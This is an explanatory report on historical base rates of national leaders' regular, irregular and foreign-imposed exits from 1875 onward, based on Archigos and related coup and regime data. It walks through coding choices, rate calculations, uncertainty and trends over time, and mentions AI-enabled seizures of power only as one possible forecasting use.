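# How often national leaders lose office by regular, irregular and foreign-imposed means, 1875 to 2026

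## What the records of leader exits contain

Most national leaders leave office because they lose an election, reach a term limit or retire, and a successor takes over under the country's own rules. Some die in office. Others lose power to a coup, a revolt or an assassin, and a few to the army of another state. Political scientists have compiled records of these exits in independent states from 1875 onward. Researchers can use them to study how often each kind of exit happens, whether any kind has become rarer, and which countries face each kind most.

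Forecasters can also use these records to estimate the chance that a government will fall to a coup next year, starting from how often governments fell to coups in the past. They might also want to use them to estimate the chance of an AI-enabled seizure of power, in which a person or small group illegitimately takes or keeps control of a state and AI does work that once needed many human supporters. To do that, they need to know exactly what the records count, because nobody compiled them with that event in mind.

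The main record is Archigos, a data set on national leaders. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, 2009) describes a version covering 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. For each leader, the data set gives the date and manner of entry into and exit from office, what happened to the leader in the year after leaving, and a few personal details such as age and gender. Earlier collections sometimes showed two people ruling the same country at once, or periods with no ruler at all, and most held little beyond dates.

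### Who counts as the leader

Goemans and colleagues name one effective leader for each independent state at any given time, the person who actually exercised power. This is the prime minister in a parliamentary system and the president in a presidential one. In mixed systems such as France and Finland, they choose the president because presidents there typically control foreign policy. In communist states, they generally choose the party chairman. Most present-day European monarchs are ceremonial, so they do not appear and their abdications would not count as exits.

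Goemans and colleagues disregard formal titles that are misleading. They treat Rafael Trujillo as the leader of the Dominican Republic between August 1938 and May 1942, when he was not president but ruled the country from behind the scenes.

Each record in the data is a leader spell, which is one leader's continuous period in office. A politician who loses office and later returns has two spells. A country that changes its prime minister every year contributes many more exits than a country with one ruler for thirty years. The shortest 5 per cent of spells lasted less than three weeks and the longest 5 per cent more than 16 years. The median was 729 days, about two years, but the mean was more than twice that because a minority of rulers stayed for decades.

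### How a spell begins and ends

A regular exit is a loss of office under the country's prevailing rules and conventions. Jimmy Carter's departure in January 1981, after his defeat in the US election, is an example. A regular exit need not be democratic, so a party chairman's retirement in a one-party state can also count if it followed that country's practice.

An irregular exit is a removal by domestic actors in breach of those rules, usually through force or the threat of it. The category includes coups, assassinations and popular revolts, such as the Iranian revolution of 1979, which ended the Shah's rule. It is broader than seizures of power. Lee Harvey Oswald's killing of John F. Kennedy in 1963 counts as an irregular exit, although the vice-president took over as the constitution prescribed.

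In a foreign-imposed exit, another state directly removes a leader, as when the Tanzanian army drove Idi Amin from power in Uganda in 1979. Some leaders die of natural causes while in office, as Francisco Franco did in Spain in 1975. Goemans and colleagues also put illness and suicide under natural death in the text of their article, but their table lists each separately.

Entries into office are classified similarly, as regular, irregular or directly imposed by another state. How one leader leaves does not determine how the next enters. If soldiers force out a president and a designated vice-president then takes over, or the legislature appoints an interim leader as the rules prescribe, the exit is irregular and the entry regular. To detect a change in the ruling group, Goemans and colleagues therefore look for the narrower case of an irregular exit followed within twelve months by a successor's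 irregular entry, which the following sections call an irregular transition. However, leaders who came to power irregularly were over three times more likely to lose it irregularly.

Some of the codings are debatable. Goemans and colleagues code an exit as irregular when domestic forces carried out the coup, even if another country orchestrated it or is believed to have done so, as with Salvador Allende in Chile and Mohammad Mossadeq in Iran. They do not try to judge the real motive behind an assassination. In a few cases, historians dispute whether a leader died naturally. A long file of case descriptions gives the reasoning and references for the contentious decisions, so a reader who disagrees with one can recode it.

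### The totals for 1875 to 2004

The article's exit table contains 3,025 spells.

| How the spell ended | Spells |
|---|---|
| Regular exit | 1,955 |
| Death by natural causes | 184 |
| Retirement through ill health | 60 |
| Suicide | 5 |
| Irregular exit | 577 |
| Foreign-imposed exit | 72 |
| Leader still in office | 169 |
| Unknown | 3 |
| All spells | 3,025 |

Because 169 leaders were still in office, there are fewer completed exits than spells. Any percentage calculated from the table therefore depends on whether those leaders are counted.

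The same article counts 72 foreign-imposed exits, in which another state removed the old leader, and 41 foreign-imposed entries, in which another state installed the new one. Adding the two figures would count some interventions twice, because the same invader can do both. An invader can also remove a leader and let local politicians choose the successor, or install a client after the previous leader has resigned, fled or died.

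For leaders who lost office after 1918, Goemans and colleagues also recorded who removed them. They had not yet coded the 148 removals from before 1919, so this detail is available for 501 irregular and foreign-imposed exits. The table below combines cases with and without foreign support.

| Who or what removed the leader, 1919 to 2004 | Exits |
|---|---|
| Military actors | 260 |
| Rebel forces | 54 |
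| Threat or use of force by another state | 45 |
| Other government actors | 42 |
| Power struggle within the military | 32 |
| Popular protest | 31 |
| Assassin acting without support | 24 |
| Other | 13 |
| Total | 501 |

A country's own military therefore carried out a little over half of these removals, even excluding the 32 power struggles in which one officer displaced another and the junta or military council stayed in place. The top line of the original breakdown lists 2,376 leaders as losing office in a "regular manner", but that total includes deaths, suicides, retirements through ill health, leaders still in office and unknowns as well as the 1,955 regular exits.

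The data record one of four basic outcomes for each leader in the year after losing office: no punishment, exile, imprisonment or death. House arrest counts as imprisonment, and refuge in a foreign embassy counts as exile. If a leader suffered more than one punishment, the data include only the most severe. Of the 1,893 leaders with a regular exit and a known fate, 1,762 went unpunished. Of the 567 with an irregular exit and a known fate, 241 went into exile, 102 went to prison, 114 died and 110 went unpunished. Of the 72 leaders whom another state removed, 39 went into exile, 16 went to prison and 1 died. These figures suggest why a ruler who expects an irregular exit might take large risks to avoid it, a point that Goemans and colleagues make about leaders who start or prolong wars.

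### Later versions

The 2009 article describes an early release. Researchers can now download version 4.1, which runs to 31 December 2015, from the University of Rochester's web page *Archigos. A Data Base on Leaders 1875*. The case descriptions have grown from about 500 pages to almost 900, but they stop at the start of 2015, a year before the data do.

Version 4.1 has 3,409 observations, according to peacesciencer's *Archigos* (2023), the documentation for a software package that includes a subset of the data. That is 384 more than in the published table. The difference is not a count of new exits, because many of the leaders still in office at the end of 2004 left during the next eleven years, and their exits change existing rows without adding any. The compilers also revise earlier entries between versions. Exit totals up to 2015 therefore require a new tabulation of the file.

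Version 4.1 appears to be the latest public release. The Rochester page lists nothing newer, and *archigos dataset* (2025), a software listing from July 2025, has the same 3,409 rows. The Political Leaders’ Affiliation Database, whose compilers catalogue data sets on leaders, also lists version 4.1 and nothing later.

Other data sets can help with the years after 2015, but none directly continues Archigos. The Political Leaders' Affiliation Database covers the effective leaders of 177 countries from 1989 to 2023. It uses the Archigos definition of an effective leader, according to Princeton University's library catalogue entry, *Political Leaders' Affiliation Database*, but its main purpose is to record leaders' birthplaces and ethnicity. Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Codebook*, describe a much longer series that begins after 1789 and includes a variable for exits. They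 define a leader loosely, as someone "at or near the apex of political power in a territory", and their territories include colonies and cities as well as countries. A researcher would have to reduce the series to one effective leader per independent state before comparing its totals with those of Archigos.

### Coup lists and records of regime change

Three other kinds of record appear in later sections. Coup lists count both successful and failed attempts to unseat a leader. Regime-breakdown data count the end of a regime, meaning the ruling group and its rules for picking leaders. Lists of foreign-imposed regime change count cases where one state brought about a change of government or institutions in another. Depending on the compiler's rules, these may include coups by local forces with foreign backing.

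Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state apparatus to unseat the sitting executive. A coup succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet coup of August 1991, which deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, therefore counts as a failed coup. Foreigners may support a coup but may not be its main actors, so the list includes the overthrow of Mossadeq in 1953 but not the fall of Amin.

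The number of coups counted depends heavily on the definition used. Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier data sets, which gave them 2,141 candidate events. They then searched news archives and other sources for the 1,259 events that they could not match to a source with an exact date. About 800 of these did not fit their definition or could not be verified. In 167 cases, mostly plots or rumours, nobody had openly challenged the leader. Another 153 were fighting by insurgents, 43 were popular protests and 25 were assassination attempts from outside the government. Most of the rejected events fitted the definitions of the researchers who had first listed them.

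The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois also counts conspiracies, which Powell and Thyne leave out. Its latest version has 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies. This total is not comparable with the 577 irregular exits in Archigos, because the periods differ, more than half of the coup events did not succeed, and many irregular exits were caused by rebels, crowds or lone assassins. Coup totals also change as compilers revise them. In a note of 29 August 2026, Powell tentatively added a coup attempt in Niger that day and warned of "substantial revisions" to the whole list in the following weeks.

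Records of regime change also differ from Archigos because a dictatorship can outlive its dictator. When François Duvalier passed power to his son, Haiti got a new leader but not a new regime. Goemans and colleagues tested how often the two kinds of change coincide by comparing Archigos with Polity, a data set that scores how democratic each country's institutions are. Out of 11,896 yearly observations, 245 contained an irregular transition, 190 contained a move across the threshold between democracy and autocracy, and only 15 contained both. The revolutions in Cuba in 1959 and Iran in 1979 were irregular transitions that replaced one non-democratic system with another and barely changed either country's Polity score. Regime-breakdown data can record such changes, which a scale of democracy misses.

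A single event can also appear in several records. OEF Data Science's *Version Notes* show that when the army took power in Myanmar in February 2021, REIGN, a data set on rulers and elections, separately recorded a successful coup and a change in the country's regime type to a military junta. Adding totals from different records would count such an event more than once.

These exit and coup records all omit seizures of power by incumbents, a gap that bears on AI-enabled seizures of power. A leader who closes parliament and rules by decree has not left office, so Archigos records no exit. Powell and Thyne exclude such "self-coups" because the sitting executive carries them out, and they removed 52 from their list of candidates. A separate data set by Alexander Baturo and Jakob Tolstrup covers takeovers by incumbents from 1918 to 2019.

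### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. Forecasters use it as a starting point. To estimate how likely the president of a long-established democracy is to lose office to a coup next year, a forecaster could use all leaders since 1875, all leaders since 1990, or only the leaders of established democracies as the reference class. Each would give a different base rate. A narrow class resembles the case at hand more closely, but it may contain too few coups to give a reliable base rate. There is no rule for choosing the class, so people who agree on every historical fact can still disagree about the forecast.

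The base rate also depends on the denominator. The share of an exit type is its percentage of all completed exits. The rate is the number of exits of that type divided by the time during which they could have happened, measured in leader-years (one leader in office for one year) or country-years (one independent state observed for one year). Forecasts for the coming year need a rate, because a share is only the probability of an exit type given that the leader leaves.

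## Turning exit counts into shares and yearly rates

Most of the work in calculating a share or a rate is deciding which event to count, how to treat leaders who are still in office, what to divide by and which years to include. The arithmetic then takes a few minutes. The last step is to estimate how far chance alone could have moved the result.

### Choosing the event

Which exits to count depends on the question. Counting only irregular exits measures how often domestic opponents force leaders out. Adding foreign-imposed exits, which raises the total for 1875 to 2004 from 577 to 649, measures how often leaders are forcibly removed by anyone. Neither total measures how often new groups take power, because both include cases like Kennedy's assassination.

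Data on irregular transitions come closer to answering that last question. Goemans and colleagues found at least one irregular transition in 245 of 11,896 country-years, or about 2.1 per 100. That is less than half the rate of irregular exits calculated below. The narrower definition probably explains most of the gap, but counting by country-year also lowers the rate, because two irregular transitions in the same country and year count as one.

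Coup rates also depend on whether they count all attempts or only successes. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu 2024) uses Powell and Thyne's list and reports 491 attempts, 245 of them successful, in over 12,000 country-years since 1950. That is about four attempts and two successful coups per 100 country-years. A government deciding how closely to watch its army might care about attempts, but the rate of successes is the one to use when forecasting who will hold power next year.

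It is also worth checking that each row in the data is a separate spell. *R/data-leaders.R*, a file of notes on the leader data in the peacesciencer software package, lists three leaders who appear two or three times in a related data set, LEAD, despite serving without a break. Counting each of those rows as a spell would add four exits that never happened.

### Handling spells that have not ended

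The formula for a share is:

**Share of one type = exits of that type ÷ all completed exits**

The published table has 3,025 spells, but in 169 of them the leader was still in office, and in three the leader left in an unknown way. Dropping both groups leaves 2,853 exits of known type, of which 577, or 20.2 per cent, were irregular. Counting all three unknown exits as irregular would raise the share to only 20.3 per cent.

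Goemans and colleagues report irregular exits as 19.1 per cent of all 3,025 spells. That figure is correct for the table, but it slightly underestimates how often spells end irregularly, because the total includes sitting leaders, some of whom will later lose office to a coup or revolt. The error is small over 130 years, since sitting leaders make up under 6 per cent of spells, but it can be large in a study of the past decade, when many of the leaders are still in office.

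An invented example shows the bias. Suppose ten leaders take office and soldiers oust one in the first year. Four others took office only a year before the data end, so the data don't cover their second year. Of the remaining five, soldiers oust one in the second year. Dividing two ousted leaders by ten gives a two-year risk of 20 per cent, but this assumes that all four recent leaders will survive their second year. A better method calculates the survival rate for each year separately. Nine in ten leaders survive the first year, and four in five of those still under observation survive the second. Multiplying these rates gives a 72 per cent chance of surviving both years, so the two-year risk is 28 per cent.

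Statisticians call this a Kaplan–Meier estimate. Goemans and colleagues use it to compare how long new democracies last, and Zhu uses it to compare leaders who took or kept power in different ways.

Leaving sitting leaders out of a share also underrepresents rulers who stay for decades, because they are more likely than prime ministers who serve briefly to be in office on the day the data end. The share therefore describes past exits and may be a poor guide to how current leaders will leave office.

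A yearly rate should include sitting leaders. They add no exits to the numerator, but their time in office belongs in the denominator because they could have lost office on any day they served. If the 169 sitting leaders had served the average length of time, leaving them out would raise the rate of irregular exits from about 4.6 to 4.8 per 100 leader-years.

### Choosing the denominator

The formula for a rate is:

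**Rate of one type = exits of that type ÷ years in which such an exit could have happened**

Goemans and colleagues give the mean time in office as 1,523.24 days. Multiplying this by 3,025 spells in office gives about 4.6 million days, or 12,600 leader-years. They do not report the shares and rates in this table, which are calculated from their published totals.

| How the spell ended | Exits | Share of completed exits | Exits per 100 leader-years |
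|---|---|---|---|
| Regular exit | 1,955 | 68.5% | 15.5 |
| Death, illness or suicide | 249 | 8.7% | 2.0 |
| Irregular exit | 577 | 20.2% | 4.6 |
| Foreign-imposed exit | 72 | 2.5% | 0.6 |
| All completed exits of known type | 2,853 | 100% | 22.6 |

The columns do not add up exactly because of rounding. At these rates, 100 leaders who each served for one year would average between four and five irregular exits in total. A foreign-imposed exit would happen about once every 175 leader-years.

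These rates are averages over very different leaders, and the risk to any one leader can also change during their time in office. Goemans and colleagues suggest, based on preliminary analyses, that the effects of an irregular entry are usually strong at first and then fade. The average rate might therefore be a poor estimate of a general's risk in the month after his coup.

A count of country-years should nearly match the 12,600 leader-years, because Archigos names one leader per state at any time. peacesciencer's *archigossums* (2025), a yearly summary of Archigos, has 14,707 country-years, but it uses version 4.1, which runs eleven years longer than the published table. Subtracting eleven years for each of the 169 countries with a sitting leader at the end of 2004 removes 1,859 country-years and leaves about 12,850, within 2 per cent of the leader-year total.

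An earlier start date may explain the rest. *data-raw/archigos.R*, a draft script in the same package, treats 1870 as the first year of the data. Assuming about 50 states were independent then, the years 1870 to 1874 would add about 250 country-years. The irregular rate is 4.5 or 4.6 per 100 either way.

Leaders already in office in 1875 also keep their true start dates, according to the script. If the published mean includes their earlier service, the denominator contains some years before 1875, when no exit could have entered the data. If fifty leaders had each served five years before 1875, removing those 250 leader-years would raise the irregular rate only to 4.7.

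Counting rows in a yearly file can also count the same year more than once. The University of Rochester page offers an older version of Archigos arranged by leader-year. In such a file, a year with three prime ministers may take up three rows, although it is only one year of exposure. Adding up days in office avoids the problem.

Adding up the years marked as irregular transitions in peacesciencer's yearly summary may miscount irregular exits. The draft script marks a year if the leader on 1 January differs from the leader on 31 December and anyone who held office that year eventually left irregularly. On US data, this rule would mark 1961, when Kennedy took over from Eisenhower after an election, as well as 1963, when Oswald killed him. It would also mark a year with two coups only once. The finished summary may follow a corrected rule, so users should test it on a few known cases before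 relying on it.

### Why shares and raw counts can mislead

The irregular share is the irregular rate divided by the rate of all exits, here 4.6 divided by 22.6. The share therefore changes when other kinds of exit become more or less common, even if coups and revolts stay as common as before.

Suppose 100 countries exist for two decades. In the second decade, their parliaments replace prime ministers twice as often as in the first, and nothing else changes.

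| | First decade | Second decade |
|---|---|---|
| Country-years | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Regular exits | 200 | 400 |
| Irregular exits | 50 | 50 |
| Irregular share of exits | 20% | 11% |
| Irregular exits per 100 country-years | 5 | 5 |

A country's risk of an irregular exit in any given year is unchanged, even though the share of exits that are irregular has fallen. A typical prime minister is now less likely to end a spell in office by losing power to a coup, but only because the spell is shorter and leaves less time for one.

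Raw counts of exits tend to rise as the number of states grows, because more leaders could lose office. Dividing 12,600 leader-years by 130 years gives an average of about 97 independent states, but 169 had a sitting leader at the end of 2004. If 50 states had a total of four irregular exits a year and 150 states later had six, the count would rise by half while the rate fell from 8 to 4 per 100 country-years.

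A rate adjusts for the number of states but not for the kind of states. If newly independent countries have more coups than older ones, the world rate can rise when they enter the data, even if no existing country has become more prone to coups. Researchers can test for this by calculating a separate rate for states that existed throughout the whole period.

### Choosing the period

The reference class includes a period, and a short, recent one contains fewer events. The rarer the type of exit, the longer the period needs to be. With 170 states, a decade contains about 1,700 leader-years. At the whole-period rates, that would produce roughly 78 irregular exits but only about 10 foreign-imposed ones. Two decades with 6 and 14 foreign-imposed exits could easily have the same underlying rate, so comparing single decades is of little use for that type.

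The numerator and denominator also have to cover the same years, and in the published breakdown of who removed each leader they don't. Goemans and colleagues left out the 148 removals from before 1919 but calculated their percentages from 2,877 spells, which still include pre-1919 leaders who left regularly or died. On that basis, the 501 coded removals make up 17.4 per cent of spells, whereas irregular and foreign-imposed exits together make up 21.5 per cent of all spells from 1875 to 2004. The printed percentage for military removals, about 9 per cent, is too low for the years since 1919 for the same reason.

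Some spells in office cross the boundary between two periods. If a ruler served from 1935 to 1955 and the later period starts in 1945, about ten leader-years count toward each period, and the exit counts toward the later one. Assigning the whole spell to one period would put about ten leader-years in the wrong place. This matters most for dictatorships, where spells can last for decades.

It is also better to fix the boundaries before looking at the results, because someone who tries many starting years and keeps the one with the largest drop will tend to find a drop even in random data. Dates chosen for independent reasons, such as the end of a world war, reduce this risk, but a researcher who already knows the history cannot eliminate it.

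### Estimating the uncertainty

Archigos aims to list every leader, so its rates describe the past with no error except coding mistakes. Forecasts based on those rates need a margin of error because they estimate the underlying risk that produced the exits, and chance affects how many coups succeed in a given period. If a few officers had hesitated, the same risk would have produced a slightly different count.

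If exits happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. An approximate 95 per cent interval is then:

**Count ± 1.96 × the square root of the count**

For 72 foreign-imposed exits, this gives 55 to 89. The approximation is poor for small counts. With four events it gives 0.1 to 7.9, whereas an exact calculation gives 1.1 to 10.2. The exact method finds the lowest and highest underlying averages that could plausibly have produced the observed count, and any statistics package can run it. (A count of zero makes the approximate interval collapse to nothing, which matters for forecasts of events that have never happened.)

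The exact intervals for the whole period are 531 to 626 irregular exits and 56 to 91 foreign-imposed ones. Dividing by 12,600 leader-years gives 4.2 to 5.0 irregular exits and 0.4 to 0.7 foreign-imposed exits per 100 leader-years. The range for foreign-imposed exits is much wider in relative terms.

Both ranges are probably too narrow, because exits cluster within countries and so are not independent. Between December 1908 and July 1915, eight Haitian presidents in succession suffered exile, prison or violent death, according to Goemans and colleagues. Those eight cases are much weaker evidence about the world than eight cases in eight different countries would be. Coup attempts are similarly concentrated. Zhu reports 23 in Bolivia, 20 in Argentina and 17 in Sudan, together 12 per cent of all attempts since 1950. South Africa had none over the same period.

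A common remedy is to resample whole countries. The researcher draws countries at random, allowing repeats, until the resampled data set has as many countries as the real one, and then calculates the rate. The spread of the results over thousands of repetitions shows how much the estimate depends on which countries are in the data. If the rate depends heavily on a few coup-prone countries, the spread will be wide.

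Foreign-imposed exits also cluster within wars, because one invader can remove the leaders of several states. The researcher could account for this by resampling wars or blocks of years rather than countries, since the linked exits are in different countries. If invaders had removed leaders in groups of three, for example, the 72 exits would amount to only 24 independent events. The approximate interval would widen from 55–89 exits to 43–101, or 0.3 to 0.8 exits per 100 leader-years. The group size is invented, but some widening seems likely.

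These intervals do not account for disagreement about coding. For example, a reader who counts the overthrow of Mossadeq as a foreign removal would move that exit into the foreign-imposed category. A few such changes would hardly affect the rate for the 577 irregular exits, but ten would change the rate for the 72 foreign-imposed exits by 14 per cent, so it is worth recalculating that rate with the disputed cases coded the other way.

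### Checking a published total

Published totals can conflict even when they come from the same data. In the introduction to the thesis, Zhu writes that Archigos contains approximately 145 irregular leader exits from 1945 to 2015 and that coups account for more than half. A later chapter of the same thesis uses the same data and the same years, but gives these figures:

| Leaders in Archigos, 1945 to 2015 | Number |
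|---|---|
| Irregular entry, then irregular exit | 158 of 308 |
| Regular entry, then irregular exit | 213 of 1,472 |
| All irregular exits | 374 |
| Irregular exits through coups | 246 |

The total cannot be 145 if irregularly installed leaders alone account for 158. The figures in the later chapter are consistent. Adding 158 and 213 gives 371, three short of that chapter's total, and those three could be leaders whom another state installed and domestic opponents later removed. Zhu does not explain the difference.

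None of the definitions in the thesis produces 145, so the figure may be a mistake or come from a subset that Zhu does not describe. It is neither the number of coups (246) nor the number of irregular exits that were not coups (128). It could be the number of irregular transitions, but Goemans and colleagues found 245 of those between 1875 and 2004 and do not say how many came after 1945. Zhu also calls the 145 "irregular leader exits" and does not mention how the successor took office.

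An independent comparison also favours the later chapter. Zhu counts an exit as a coup if Archigos attributes it to the military or other government actors without foreign support. Goemans and colleagues list 295 such exits from 1919 to 2004. Even if all 145 were coups, at least 150 of the 295 would have to fall between 1919 and 1944, when there were fewer states. A total of 246 coups after 1945 is much easier to believe.

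The error also affects a comparison in the introduction, where Zhu calls the 245 successful coups on Powell and Thyne's list "an even higher number" than the Archigos count. Archigos contains 246 coups, so the two totals are almost identical, although they cover different years and may not include the same events.

In the later chapter, Zhu reports that 14.5 per cent of leaders who entered office regularly left irregularly (213 of 1,472). If those 1,472 include leaders still in office at the end of 2015, the figure understates the share who will eventually leave irregularly.

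For irregular exits from 1945 to 2015, 374 is a better figure than 145, though a new count from version 4.1 would settle the total. A forecaster who used 145 would underestimate the rate by a factor of about 2.6.

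## How regular and irregular exits have changed since 1875

The rate of irregular exits fell by roughly half after 1989. Between 1945 and 1989, leaders lost power to coups, revolts and assassins about as often per country-year as they had before 1919. These estimates combine totals from several studies, because the published tables do not divide the Archigos data into eras.

Goemans and colleagues count 148 irregular or foreign-imposed exits in the 44 years before 1919 and 501 in the 86 years from 1919 to 2004, so the yearly average rose from 3.4 to 5.8. The number of independent states grew faster, from roughly 50 to 169 over the whole period. If there were 55 states on average before 1919 and 114 afterwards, the rate fell from about 6.1 to 5.1 exits per 100 country-years.

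That is a small fall, and the second figure averages the coup-heavy decades of the Cold War with the much quieter ones that followed.

### The rate from 2001 to 2014

*Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014), a forecasting study based on Archigos, reports 45 irregular leadership changes in up to 168 countries during the quieter years from March 2001 to March 2014. That is about 2 per 100 country-years, since 168 countries observed for 157 months give about 2,200 country-years. The rate would be slightly higher if some countries entered the data late.

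Beger and colleagues' total includes irregular entries as well as irregular exits. They count 40 irregular exits between March 2001 and December 2013, or 1.9 per 100 country-years (exact 95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 2.5). The average for 1875 to 2004 was 4.6, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

### Estimates for each era

The rate for 2001 to 2013 also makes it possible to estimate earlier eras by subtraction:

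- **1875 to 1918.** The published breakdown attributes 50 of the 501 later removals to foreign states, which leaves 451 irregular exits from 1919 to 2004. Archigos has 577 in total, so about 126 happened before 1919.
- **1919 to 1944.** Zhu counts 374 irregular exits from 1945 to 2015. If they continued at 3.1 a year after 2004, as in the data of Beger and colleagues, about 34 fell between 2005 and 2015. That leaves 340 for 1945 to 2004, and therefore about 111 for 1919 to 1944.
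- **1945 to 1989 and 1990 to 2015.** The unknown here is the 1990s. If the rate from 1990 to early 2001 was the same as in the following years, there were 82 irregular exits between 1990 and 2015. If it was twice as high, there were 117. The remaining 257 to 292 happened between 1945 and 1989.

| Period | Irregular exits | Assumed average number of states | Irregular exits per 100 country-years |
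|---|---|---|---|
| 1875–1918 | about 126 | 55 | 5.2 |
| 1919–1944 | about 111 | 65 | 6.6 |
| 1945–1989 | 257–292 | 124 | 4.6–5.2 |
| 1990–2015 | 82–117 | 170 | 1.9–2.7 |
| 2016–2025 | 16–25 | 171 | 0.9–1.5 |

The break falls at the start of 1945 because Zhu's total begins then. The last row comes from the provisional list of events later in this section.

The assumed numbers of states add up to about 12,200 country-years by the end of 2004, within 3 per cent of the total calculated from the mean time in office, but the number for a single era could still be wrong. The subtraction also mixes different versions of Archigos, so the figure for 1919 to 1944 could easily be wrong by ten or twenty exits.

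### When the fall began

The rate appears to have dropped after the Second World War, from 6.6 to about 5 per 100 country-years. But this only returned it to about its level before 1919, and the drop depends on the least certain figure in the table. The decline after 1989 is larger, between 40 and 65 per cent.

That decline depends in turn on the assumption about the 1990s. The rate would have stayed level from 1945 to 2015 only if there had been about 120 irregular exits between January 1990 and February 2001, or 6.3 per 100 country-years, which is higher than the Cold War average.

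Gleditsch, Olar and Radean, in *Going, going, gone?*, use version 4.0 of Archigos to plot the irregular share of all exits for each year. The share fell from about one-third in the 1970s to a low of less than one-tenth after the 1990s. The average for 1875 to 2004 was 20 per cent, so the share in the 1970s was unusually high.

The fall therefore probably began between the 1970s and the mid-1990s. The estimates above do not give a more exact date because they cover 1945 to 1989 as a single period.

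### Regime breakdown since 1789

In a much longer record, the change also comes well after 1945. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries, colonies and semi-autonomous territories between 1789 and 2016. It defines a regime as a set of rules for choosing leaders, and records when each one began, when it ended and the main process that brought it down.

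Djuve and colleagues set a low threshold for what counts as a new regime. An earlier data set by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz treats Iran as a single regime from 1925 to 1979, but Djuve and colleagues divide those years at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. Across the country-years that both data sets cover, they count 925 regimes, compared with 487 in the earlier data. Some of the regime breakdowns they count are peaceful reforms, such as extending the vote to women in a country that already held competitive elections.

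Djuve and colleagues used a Bayesian change-point model to find out when breakdowns became more or less common. The model divides the period into segments and assumes that the yearly frequency of breakdown varies around a constant average within each one. It estimates where the segments begin and end and the probability that each year belongs to each segment. The researcher has to choose the number of breaks. Djuve and colleagues tried two to five, and four fitted the data best.

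In the model, the frequency of regime breakdowns shifted in 1798, 1881, 1913 and 1995, but not at or near 1945. Breakdowns were frequent from 1798 to 1881 and from 1913 to 1995, and much less frequent in between and after 1995. Between 1880 and the First World War, 1 to 5 per cent of regimes broke down each year. In 1848, a year of revolutions across Europe, about 20 per cent did, and the figure was almost as high just after each world war.

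The exact year 1995 means little, because the model allows only sudden steps and would show even a gradual decline through the 1980s and 1990s as a step. The model also combines every kind of breakdown, including peaceful ones. Djuve and colleagues plot a smoothed yearly frequency for coups alone, which peaks in the 1960s and 1970s and then drops rapidly. Coups were also relatively frequent in the 1840s, 1850s and 1930s.

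Djuve and colleagues, who study regimes rather than leaders, find a calm period from 1881 to 1913, but the estimated rate of irregular exits by leaders from 1875 to 1918 is as high as during the Cold War. One likely reason for the difference is that many irregular exits, such as the assassination of US president William McKinley in 1901, did not end a regime. Djuve and colleagues also include colonies, where a colonial power could keep the same regime in place for decades.

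*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Knutsen, Djuve and Wig 2020), the published version of the study, covers more than 2,000 regimes and again finds cycles rather than a steady trend. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig note in a later blog post, *Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?*, that military coups were more or less absent in the 1860s and became more frequent a decade later. They call it naïve to think that coups are a thing of the past.

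That warning seems fair. The calm before 1913 lasted 32 years, while the current one had lasted only 21 when their data ended. But two calm periods in two centuries are too few to show that breakdowns follow a regular cycle, or to predict when the next wave would start. The finding gives more reason to avoid assuming that the decline will continue than to predict a reversal.

### Regular exits and the spread of elections

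Regular exits made up a growing share of all exits after the 1970s, as irregular exits declined. Over the longer period, however, shares and rates moved in opposite directions.

Version 4.1 of Archigos has 3,409 spells in office, and Zhu's table covers 1,780 leaders since 1945, excluding those whom another state installed. That leaves roughly 1,460 to 1,630 spells that ended before 1945, depending on whether Zhu's figure includes the leaders still in office at the end of 2015.

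| | 1875–1944 | 1945–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular exits | about 237 | 374 |
| Irregular exits per 100 country-years | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| Irregular share of completed exits | 15–16% | 21–23% |
| All other exits per 100 country-years | 30–34 | 12–14 |

The irregular share of exits rose even though a leader's yearly risk of irregular exit fell by about a third, because other exits, most of them regular, became far less frequent. These estimates imply that the average spell in office lasted between two and a half and three years before 1945 and more than five years afterwards. Many governments in the earlier period probably fell in parliament or served short fixed terms, and many of the states that became independent after 1945 had rulers who stayed in power for decades.

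Regular exits were common before 1945, but voters did not necessarily cause them. A monarch could dismiss a prime minister, a parliamentary majority could collapse, or a president could hand over to an ally from the same party. In *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, Przeworski (2014) analysed more than 3,000 elections since 1788 and found that they had rarely led to a peaceful change of government, and that most of these changes were recent. As of 2008, 68 countries had never had an election that transferred power from one party to another.

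Przeworski also found that the first transfer of power after an election defeat is the hardest. Once a government has lost an election and left, later governments are more likely to do the same, and the practice often becomes entrenched. Exits after election defeats were therefore the type of regular exit that spread in the later twentieth century. This matters for a forecast because a country where two parties have already replaced each other in office has shown that its rulers will leave when they lose. Archigos also records retirements within the ruling party as regular exits, but these don't show that rulers would accept defeat.

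### From coups to protest

The way leaders are forced out has also changed. From 1919 to 2004, the military carried out 256 of the 501 removals (51 per cent) without foreign support, and popular protest accounted for 31 (6 per cent). For the years after March 2001, Beger and colleagues attribute 35 per cent of cases to military coups and 38 per cent to mass protest.

These percentages are probably shares of the 40 irregular exits rather than the 45 leadership changes, because 14 out of 40 is 35 per cent and 15 out of 40 rounds to 38 per cent, whereas no whole number out of 45 rounds to 35 per cent. If so, protest accounted for only one more exit than coups.

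The decline of coups contributed more to this change than the growth of protest. Military removals fell from about 2.6 per 100 country-years in 1919–2004 to about 0.65 in 2001–2013. Removals through protest roughly doubled, from about 0.3 to 0.7, though some of that rise may be due to broader coding.

Romanian prime minister Emil Boc resigned in early 2012. His government had become unpopular because of austerity measures it adopted to obtain a loan from the International Monetary Fund, and changes to health-care laws then set off open protests. Beger and colleagues code his exit as irregular because he left under pressure from protesters. Under their rule, any leader who resigns unwillingly in the face of mass protest has left irregularly, unless he has lost an election or reached a term limit. They applied this rule when they extended the Archigos data to cases from 2012 onward.

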